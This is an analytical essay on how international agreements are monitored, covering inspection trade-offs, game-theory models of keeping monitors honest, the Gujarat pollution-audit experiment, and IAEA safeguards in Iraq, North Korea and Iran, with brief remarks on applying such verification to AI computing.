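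A 1951 CIA report noted that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964. Similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement, after satellites had made it possible to count missiles without entering the other country.

In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington was asking for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides also disagreed about other matters, including how inspections would work. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.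 Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not the results of technical calculations.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections in the 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not track these missiles reliably because they moved on trucks. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. It later proposed access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew this would miss some violations, but they considered it good enough. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its military was exaggerating the danger of inspections.

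These cases make it likely that the trade-off is a common obstacle, but they don't show how often it is decisive. The arms races in the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Officials would probably have written about the danger of spying even if talks had failed mainly for another reason, such as domestic politics. The contrasts within each case are stronger evidence, because the same governments reached agreements when they could monitor from outside or limit what inspectors saw.

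### Can a monitor publish only the verdict?

The INF sensor suggests a solution. Inspectors may need to examine a great deal to find out whether a state has complied, but the other state needs to know only the answer. A third party could have the necessary access, report "complied" or "did not comply", and keep everything else secret. This would still deter cheating, as the law merchant's short record does, because deterrence depends on the chance of a report, not on how much evidence the monitor publishes. In the example with a 15% chance of success, a perfect filter would leave A's value from war at 5.5. The inspections would then have to catch at least 71% of failed attempts, but they could exceed that rate by any amount without endangering B.

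For the filter to work, the two states have to trust the monitor in different ways. A must believe that the monitor will find cheating and report it, even when the report is unwelcome. B must believe that the monitor will report nothing else, and that A's spies cannot get the information some other way. After the CIA penetrated the inspection teams, Iraq had good reason to doubt that its information was safe from spies. Even an honest monitor can leak information if its staff or computers are not secure.

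It is safer not to collect the secrets at all. If B can check in advance what a sensor records, it can rely less on the inspectors' discretion, while A can test whether the same sensor recognises a banned missile. Some researchers hope to build comparable filters into AI chips, which could show how the chips had been used without revealing the details of the work. Daley argues that the inspected side should be able to verify what a monitoring system collected, kept and disclosed. No one has yet shown that this is possible for advanced AI computing against the intelligence services of a powerful state.

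Many short answers can together reveal a lot. A series of routine reports about a computing site might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable its equipment is. An opponent could combine the reports with satellite images and electricity data, or store them until it had better tools to analyse them. B therefore has to consider what the whole series might reveal, not just the next report. If B responds by restricting access, A becomes less certain that B is complying and may demand more access.

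The filter also makes a verdict harder to check. If the monitor reports a violation by B, A may want to see the evidence before abandoning a valuable agreement, and B may want to see it to defend itself. Some technical disputes can go to a small group of experts whom both sides trust with the details. Where no such group exists, governments must judge the verdict largely by the monitor's reputation.

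## What keeps the monitor honest?

If a monitor publishes only its verdict, the parties have to trust that the verdict is accurate. Searching for violations takes effort, and a monitor can skip the search and still report that it found none. If it does find cheating, it can take a bribe to keep quiet. A monitor can also extort an honest party by threatening a false accusation, or favour the side that chose it or pays it.

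Favouritism is the easiest of these failures to correct, as long as everyone knows how strong it is. Suppose the two fishing countries have a temptation α of 2, and the monitor reports on each of them separately. As before, a country that it reports must pay its partner (α − 1)/(d − e), where d is the probability of detection and e is the probability of a false alarm. If e is 5% for both countries, but d is 90% for one and 45% for the monitor's favourite, then payments of 1.18 for the ordinary country and 2.5 for the favourite give both enough reason to be honest. This correction fails if nobody knows the size of the bias, or if the monitor never reports its favourite.

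### Why wouldn't a judge blackmail honest traders?

Later in their paper, Milgrom and colleagues let the judge demand a bribe from a trader who owes nothing, threatening to tell the trader's next partner that he has an unpaid judgment. The judge always carries out this threat if the trader refuses, and the trader cannot warn other merchants.

Even so, the judge gains nothing from the threat if traders refuse to pay. A trader who refuses stays away for one period and then comes back, so the judge gets no bribe and loses his fee for the query. Traders refuse because they expect that if they pay once, the judge will make a new demand every period and take everything they could earn.

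A trader who pays the bribe therefore has no future profits to protect. He does best to cheat his partner and ignore the judgment, which earns him α − Q minus the bribe, where Q is the price of a query. If he refuses, he earns nothing this period but keeps his future profits. He will refuse even a tiny bribe if

α − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

The same condition appears in Theorem 4 of the paper as α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). If both this condition and the condition for an honest judge hold, there is an equilibrium in which the judge never asks for a bribe.

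With an honest judge, a trader's future profits had to be worth at least α − 1. Now they must be worth at least α − Q, which is higher by one period's profit, because a trader who refuses misses a trade. In the paper's last numerical example, where α is 7 and Q is one third, the requirement rises from 6 to 6.67, and the lowest δ that meets it rises from 0.90 to about 0.91.

The result depends heavily on what traders expect. If they thought one small payment would settle the matter, many would rather pay it than lose a period's trade.

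The paper acknowledges that bribes from guilty traders are harder to prevent, and it does not solve this problem. If the judge hides a trader's unpaid judgment, the trader can cheat his next partner, ignore the new judgment too, and earn α − Q. In the same example he earns 6.67 and can offer the judge a share. The judge's income from an honest trade is at most the two query fees, which total 0.67. Unlike in extortion, both the judge and the trader gain, at the expense of the next merchant.

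### How do you pay someone to look?

A judge has a complaint to examine, but when an inspector reports no violations, nobody can tell whether he looked. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that gives the inspector a reason to look.

A working version of the paper, Rahman (2010), introduces the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who employs Bob to check each night that the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays the bonus for reporting no mismatch, he will report none, again without counting. If his pay is the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

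Ann solves this by taking money from the till on some nights without telling Bob. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to find out which report will earn him his wage.

The paper then adds a worker, Friday, who can work or shirk, while Robinson can check on him or rest. Working and checking each take one unit of effort. With probability μ, the owner secretly tells Friday to work, and otherwise tells him to shirk. When Robinson checks, he earns 1/μ for confirming that Friday worked as instructed, 1/(1 − μ) for confirming that he shirked as instructed, and nothing for a report that doesn't match the instruction.

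With μ at 0.9, these payments are 1.11 and 10. If Robinson checks, he earns 2 on average, or 1 after the cost of his effort. If he rests and always reports work, he earns 1.11 nine times out of ten, which averages 1. If he rests and always reports shirking, he earns 10 one time in ten, which also averages 1. He is therefore indifferent between checking and resting, and slightly higher payments would make him prefer to check.

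Friday earns his wage only when the owner has told him to work and Robinson confirms that he did. If Friday shirks without permission, Robinson will report that too, because he assumes it is one of the owner's tests. The owner can also save money by asking Robinson to check only occasionally and paying Friday more each time a check confirms his work.

For this to work, any cheating by Friday must change what the reports are likely to show, at least when somebody occasionally checks. Rewards also have to grow as tests become rarer. If the owner stages one test in a hundred, Robinson must get 100 for spotting it. And the tests have to stay secret, because if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, Robinson can collect his pay without looking.

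Staged violations can also be expensive or dangerous. The owner loses only some of Friday's work, but no government would let a laboratory release a deadly virus to test its inspectors. Rahman suggests using a harmless action instead, such as having Friday change the colour of his socks. American airport security does something similar by adding images of bombs to its X-ray screens.

Testing a monitor with a harmless staged violation works only if the violation resembles a real one. If every test involves the same harmless item, such as socks, the inspector will learn to watch for that item. Tests are also awkward between rival states, because one state might spot the other's staged violation with its own satellites and retaliate, and a state that really had cheated could claim it was taking part in a test.

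### Can monitors watch one another?

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) notes that this contract has another weakness, because the person who sets the tests could collude with the worker. Strulovici shows that adding a second monitor to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on can fail however long the chain is.

In the model, each monitor investigates whether the previous one made a false accusation. Investigating takes effort and does not always uncover the truth. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can report it and collect a reward, or take a bribe from the wrongdoer to stay silent. The wrongdoer will pay up to the penalty he faces, so the reward must be at least as large as that penalty.

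But a large reward tempts the monitor to make an accusation without investigating. The penalty for a false accusation must be larger than the reward to deter him, because he might escape it. The next monitor then needs a reward at least as large as that penalty, and so on along the chain. If a false accuser has an 80% chance of being punished, each reward must be at least 1.25 times the one before. The required reward is about 9 times the original after ten links and about 87 times after twenty. Strulovici proves that if investigations can miss the truth and rewards cannot grow without limit, no monitor in a chain free of collusion will investigate truthfully.

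This assumes that the monitors have no conscience and that each can make a deal with his neighbour. A short chain can still work if it ends with somebody who would tell the truth anyway. Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on some people behaving ethically. This is plausible, but a treaty can't easily ensure it.

### What if witnesses are afraid to talk?

Monitors often rely on employees and other witnesses, who may fear revenge. Suppose an inspector visits a company whenever an employee complains and at no other time. The manager can then infer from any visit that someone has complained. He can threaten to punish the likely informants after any visit, and if the threat works, he never has to carry it out, because no one complains and the inspector never comes.

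A manager may threaten to punish employees who complain to an inspector. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) show that the inspector can weaken this threat by also visiting sometimes when nobody has complained. Employees can then plausibly deny that they caused a visit. The manager would have to punish employees who had kept quiet too, and he loses something each time he punishes someone.

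In one of the paper's examples, a corrupt manager gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if he is investigated. Given the example's other payoffs, he can silence the informant if an investigation is more than about 9.7 times as likely after a complaint as without one. The best policy is then to investigate half of all complaints and about 5% of the cases without a complaint. Investigating half is enough because a 50% chance of losing 10 cancels the gain of 5. If the inspector investigated every complaint, she would have to investigate about 10% of the other cases to protect informants equally well, and most of the extra investigations would be of honest managers.

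A lack of complaints could mean that there is little corruption or that people are scared. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite an analysis of eBay in which 99.1% of feedback was positive, and they say threats of retaliation made it uninformative. They advise starting with enough random investigations to get people to complain, then increasing random and complaint-driven investigations in the same proportion. If complaints then fall, it is probably because there is less corruption rather than more fear.

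Giving informants cover also protects people who make false complaints out of malice, so an inspector who acts on complaints still needs to investigate before accusing anyone.

### Should a monitor care about the result?

Sanchez and Urpelainen (2014), in *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions*, question the common assumption that international monitors report accurately. In their theory, a monitor may fail to collect information, or may collude with a rule-breaking state by hiding what it knows. They find that institutions can improve monitoring by avoiding ruthless sanctions. One possible reason, based on Strulovici's model, is that a state facing a larger penalty will pay more for silence, so the monitor needs a larger reward to refuse the bribe.

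Sanchez and Urpelainen also find that monitors with their own motivation generally achieve better results than neutral bureaucrats. A monitor that cares about fish stocks has a reason to count the catch even if nobody will check its work, but it may also be too quick to report a violation. Frequent false alarms can destroy most of the value of an agreement in the fishing game, so a monitor's motivation is useful only if it also requires strong evidence before it reports a violation.

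Campaign groups often have this kind of motivation. *NGO Monitoring and the Legitimacy of International Cooperation* uses a formal model to show that their scrutiny can help governments make credible promises to one another. The scrutiny also makes failure more damaging for governments, so they may prefer to keep the groups out. In the model, campaign groups are most useful to governments when cooperation requires relatively little sacrifice, which limits how much the groups can help with the most tempting violations.

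### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors?

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits from some of its dirtiest factories since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement.

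Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors could lose their licence for filing false reports, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000.

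The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, entered a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
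- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. It ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

The researchers also repeated some readings at plants under the old system. Auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

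The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so better incentives seem to have changed how the same firms behaved. The change was incomplete, since 39% of their particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

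The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

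The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator penalised plants. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Only the regulator could punish plants, so truthful reports from the auditors changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

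The researchers tested the four changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the pay incentive helped. The gains may not last, because auditors and colleges could eventually learn to collude. The researchers tentatively estimate the extra costs at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300.

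### Who should choose, pay and recheck a monitor?

In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hires its own auditor. The Gujarat results are a good reason not to copy this arrangement. Parties to an agreement could instead draw a monitor by lot from a list they have all approved. If a monitor needs a long time to understand a site, the appointment could last several years, provided no party can end it early because it dislikes a report.

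The monitor should be paid from a common fund, and its fee should not depend on whether it finds a violation. The fee has to cover the cost of doing the work properly, but a generous fee is not enough, since a monitor that nobody checks could keep the extra money instead of spending it on the work.

Rechecks are often safer than staged violations. They work best when conditions vary on their own, as pollution levels do, because the monitor cannot guess what a second inspector will find. However, the second inspector needs access to the same sites, and a state that already worries about what the first inspector will learn may find that hard to accept.

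The more a country can gain by cheating, the more the monitor must stand to lose by lying. With α at 2, cheating brings a country an extra 1 per season, so the country might offer the monitor slightly less than 1 for each false report. Suppose a second inspector rechecks 20% of reports and spots every false one among them, and a monitor caught lying loses its job for good. Let s be what the monitor earns per season beyond its costs and what it could earn elsewhere. With δ at 0.9, its future earnings are worth 9s, and a 20% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.8s. The monitor will refuse the bribe if s is at least 0.56, a little over half of what each country earns from an honest season.

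If the second inspector rechecked every report, s could be as low as 0.11. If α is 7, the cheat gains 6, and rechecking 20% of reports would require an s of about 3.3. That is more than the two countries together earn from an honest season, so they would have to pay for more rechecks instead.

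## Do IAEA safeguards work by making cheating visible?

The IAEA has some of the features that keep a monitor honest. Its member states pay for inspections through a common budget, whatever the inspectors find. The inspected state does not choose its inspectors, but it can reject individual ones, and in September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors there.

The agency's main task comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and agree to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material on their territory. They may still run reactors and enrich uranium. The agency has no power to stop a state from building a bomb, but under the standard agreement, safeguards are meant to detect any diversion of material in time and to deter it "by the risk of early detection".

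### From a declaration to the Security Council

The state first gives the agency an inventory of its nuclear material and the designs of its plants, then reports every later change. Iran, for example, has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location.

Inspectors compare these reports with each plant's records, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples for analysis. For every plant, they add what came in to the opening inventory, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the amount measured there. The difference is the "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero in plants that handle powders, liquids or gases, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes.

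Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened a container, so inspectors don't need to measure its contents again. The agency calls this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge". If someone removes the cameras, inspectors have to take new measurements, and they may never learn what happened while the cameras were gone.

These checks mainly test whether a state's declaration is correct. The Additional Protocol, an agreement the agency introduced in 1997, helps test whether it is also complete. A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its factories for equipment such as centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that pick up microscopic traces of uranium. More than 140 states have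 brought the protocol into force.

The inspectors' findings go to the agency's Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. Monitoring ends with that report. The Board then votes on whether the state has broken its agreement, which is a judgement by governments rather than a measurement. The vote resembles the law merchant's verdict, except that the governments have interests in the case.

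The Board can find that the agency is unable to verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material, as it did with Iran in June 2025. It does not have to prove that the state diverted any. Without this rule, a state could avoid a bad report by keeping inspectors out.

Enforcement begins after the Board's finding. The Board can impose some mild penalties itself, such as cutting off the agency's technical help. Its main step is to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes it. The agency's founding statute requires this referral after a finding of non-compliance, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by four Western powers. The Board nevertheless delayed referring Iran for more than a year.

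### How much material, and how soon?

The agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the current figures. The uranium figures include only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
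|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, or uranium enriched to 20% or more, not yet used in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The quantities go back to a report that experts wrote for the UN in 1967, and the agency's advisers adopted them in the 1970s. They are the amounts a state without experience would need for its first bomb, including the material it would lose in processing. The figure for low-enriched uranium is three times as high because enriching it further leaves some of the uranium-235 behind.

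Cochran and Paine, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, argued in 1995 that these figures are about eight times too high. They estimated that a technically skilled state could get an explosion equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT from 1 kg of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb, an early design, used about 6 kg.

The detection goals are based on the conversion times in the third column. The match is loose for the most dangerous materials, since a state with plutonium metal could have bomb parts in ten days, while the detection goal is one month. The goals also cover only detection, but deterrence depends on the whole delay until other states respond, as the fishing example showed.

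The agency has traditionally aimed for a detection probability of at least 90% and a false-alarm probability of no more than 5%, the same figures as for the careful monitor in the fishing example. This is realistic at a reactor, because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, but much harder at a large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel.

Suppose such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1%, or 80 kg. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg. If the state takes 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to 6%. The chance of detection would reach 90% only if the state took about 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities.

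An alarm that is barely more likely after cheating than after honesty does not deter cheating, since the fishing countries needed one that was at least α times as likely after cheating. At these plants the agency therefore relies on frequent partial balances, cameras and inspectors who are almost always present.

### How many sites do inspectors need to visit?

Inspection games are models of an inspector and a party that may break the rules. Avenhaus, Canty, Kilgour, von Stengel and Zamir review them in *Inspection Games in Arms Control* (1996). In the simplest version, a state that violates an agreement gains b if nobody sees it and loses c if the inspector catches it, while a state that complies gets 0. If the chance of detection is d, a violation is worth (1 − d)b − dc on average. This is no better than complying if

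d ≥ b/(b + c).

Let b be 1 and c be 3, so that d must be at least 0.25. Suppose a state has 20 sites, it would cheat at one of them, and an inspection there would find the violation with probability 0.9. If inspectors choose n sites at random, d is 0.9 × n/20. Five inspections give a d of 0.225, which is too low, but six give 0.27, which is enough. The inspectors can therefore leave 14 sites uninspected, provided the state can't predict which ones. If the state has to cheat at two sites, inspectors making the same six inspections catch it 48% of the time.

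An inspector who is certain that the state will comply would skip the inspection to save money, and the state would then cheat. If neither side can commit in advance, the state cheats just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. Suppose inspecting a site costs 1, the inspector's side loses 50 from an undetected violation, and an inspection has a 90% chance of finding a violation and avoiding that loss. The state then cheats about 2.2% of the time, since 0.022 × 0.9 × 50 is about 1. Raising c, the state's loss if caught, doesn't change this figure and only allows the inspector to come less often.

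An inspector who can publicly commit to a rate of inspection does better, because a rate just above the threshold makes the state comply every time. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this "inspector leadership". A permanent agency with published goals and a budget that does not depend on whether any state currently looks suspicious has this advantage.

The agency has some control over d but almost none over c, which depends on what governments do with its report. If only a third of discovered violations led to punishment, and the state otherwise kept its gain, the detection probability would have to be 0.75, and inspectors would need to visit 17 of the 20 sites. If fewer than about 28% of discovered violations were punished, visiting all 20 would not be enough.

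The calculation also assumes that inspectors have a complete list of sites. If the state cheats at a twenty-first site that it never declared, d is zero no matter how many of the declared sites inspectors visit.

### Why does this treaty have its own inspectors?

Dai distinguishes four kinds of monitoring by whether governments share the victims' interests and whether victims can easily detect a violation. Only one of the four calls for an inspectorate like the IAEA.

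| | Victims can detect violations easily | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect them** | Victims complain and their governments take up the case (trade) | The treaty organisation looks for violations (nuclear weapons, loans from the International Monetary Fund) |
| **Governments do not** | Victims and campaign groups report violations (human rights) | Campaign groups look for violations (many environmental treaties) |

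The victims of a secret bomb programme are other states, so governments have strong reason to want a good monitor. But the programme does no visible harm until the bomb exists. The law merchant could wait for victims to complain, whereas the IAEA has to discover the violation itself.

When an agreement has many members, sharing one inspectorate is cheaper than having each state spy on all the others. But every government would prefer the others to pay for it. Dai argues that a few states may have so much at stake that they would pay the whole cost if necessary. This roughly fits the IAEA, since the United States alone provides about a quarter of its regular budget.

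*Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010) borrows two terms from research on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. A "police patrol" is a regular search for violations, like the IAEA's. A "fire alarm" relies on complaints from those affected, as in investment treaties that let a foreign company take a government to arbitration. States can also gather information themselves, for example with satellites or earthquake sensors. The three methods often work together, and the IAEA has relied heavily on tips from governments.

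Dai warns against using the IAEA's inspectorate as a model for environmental treaties, where governments may not want violations exposed. The same warning applies to proposals for an AI treaty modelled on the IAEA, because the design depends on governments fearing each other's violations more than the exposure of their own.

### Iraq before 1991

Throughout the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets at undeclared sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

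The agency had the right to request a "special inspection" at undeclared sites, but it had never used this right and had no evidence to justify a request. Foreign intelligence services also missed most of the programme.

The truth came out only because Iraq lost a war. In 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, a power that no ordinary safeguards agreement provides. That June, they photographed trucks carrying parts of the electromagnets away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The Board found Iraq in non-compliance the following month. (Iraq's later obstruction of inspectors is a different problem, in which access threatened the regime's security.)

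Iraq also tried to use material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors checked the fuel in November and found it all there. Inspections were six months apart, which left plenty of time to begin the work, and it was the bombing in January 1991 that ended it. By then Iraq was already under sanctions and facing an invasion, so a bad report from the IAEA would have done it little further harm.

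The agency changed its methods as a result. In 1992 the Board asked states to report a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it, under a rule called modified Code 3.1. The old rule normally required states to submit the plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Board also confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites. The Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

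### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea brought its safeguards agreement into force in April 1992. In its first declaration, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, all in 1990.

Inspectors took samples from the plant and found that this account could not be right. One form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium's composition also didn't match that of the waste it had supposedly come from.

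The analysis proved that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite photographs showed two likely waste stores that North Korea seemed to have disguised. In February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection of both, which would probably have shown how much was missing.

North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea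 then expelled the inspectors, broke the seals on about 8,000 used fuel rods, and left the treaty. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

The monitoring was close to a success. Within a year of North Korea's first declaration, the agency had caught it lying. But other states had no response that they were willing to use and that North Korea feared enough. The evidence did help produce the freeze, which probably delayed the bomb by several years.

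### Iran from the 2015 deal to late 2026

In 2002, an exile group revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council first ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and then imposed a series of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

A 2015 deal between Iran and six major powers suspended those sanctions. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride and to enrich it to no more than 3.67%. Instruments measured enrichment continuously, and inspectors could follow uranium from the mine onwards and visit the workshops that made centrifuges. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the parties had to settle the matter within 24 days.

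The limits also gave other states time to respond. Before the deal, Iran would have needed two or three months to produce enough material for a bomb, and the deal extended this to about a year. The deal let any of the other parties bring back the UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this.

The Iran nuclear deal failed even though the monitoring worked. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was within the main limits, but the United States withdrew in May 2018, objecting among other things that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. No monitor could have helped, since the withdrawal was public. A year later Iran began openly exceeding the limits, and inspectors reported each step.

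Iran started to restrict what inspectors could see in February 2021, when it stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), inspectors have had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since then, so the agency doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. But it could still measure the uranium. It estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, and it had verified all but 8 kg of this stockpile. The stockpile contains up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

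On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation.

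By November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the facilities that the attacks had spared. Then the Board asked for a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement that governed the visits. Inspections stopped again after new American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections seemed likely to resume. But the fighting started again within weeks.

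Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) gives the latest position in its coverage of the Board's meeting on 19 November. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter. Elsewhere they depend largely on commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

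The IAEA cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is or how much remains, though it believes most of the 60% material survived the 2025 strikes, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect diversion of unused uranium at this level of enrichment within one month, but by the November meeting its inspectors had not seen the stockpile for seventeen months.

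Iran blames the attacks for the lack of access. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, its ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), said that nobody could provide safe access during a war, and that international law excuses a state from duties that events have made impossible. He also pointed out that the agency has never reported the diversion of even a gram of material in Iran. This is a weak defence on its own, because inspectors who cannot see the uranium cannot report its diversion. The four Western powers reply that no technical obstacle prevents a visit now, and that the inspectors are ready.

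In November, Iran gave another reason for refusing inspections, saying they would provide intelligence for the next attack. The transparency–security trade-off was unusually direct here because two states had bombed sites under safeguards. A photograph of intact uranium containers in a tunnel would reassure the Board but also show an attacker where to strike. Iran might equally be using this danger as an excuse to keep a secret stockpile. As in Iraq's case, the refusal alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

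On 9 September 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto new sanctions, so ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) described punishment as unlikely. The procedure in the 2015 deal had already restored earlier UN sanctions in 2025, but Russia and China do not accept them as valid. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that at a Council meeting in October, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, asked Iran for immediate access. Inspectors were still waiting for access in November.

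### Do safeguards deter?

Nearly all the states under full safeguards have no nuclear weapons, but this is poor evidence that safeguards deter cheating, because most of these states never tried to get them. Koremenos and Raustiala note that states often write treaties that commit them to little more than they would do anyway. A country with no interest in the bomb gives up almost nothing by accepting inspectors, and it would have the same good record without them.

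In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to account for how inclined each state was to join such treaties, and still found that members of the NPT were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that the treaty matters, but the study can't isolate the effect of the inspectors, because membership also brings access to nuclear trade and makes it politically harder to start a weapons programme.

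The known violations say more about what inspectors can do. Before its 2025 decision on Iran, the Board had found six states in non-compliance.

| State | Year of finding | How the violation came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Inspections after its defeat in war |
| Romania | 1992 | A new government reported what its predecessor had done |
| North Korea | 1993 | The agency's analysis of samples |
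| Libya | 2004 | Libya admitted its programme after secret talks with the United States and Britain |
| Iran | 2005 | An exile group named secret sites |
| Syria | 2011 | Foreign intelligence, after Israel had bombed a suspected reactor |

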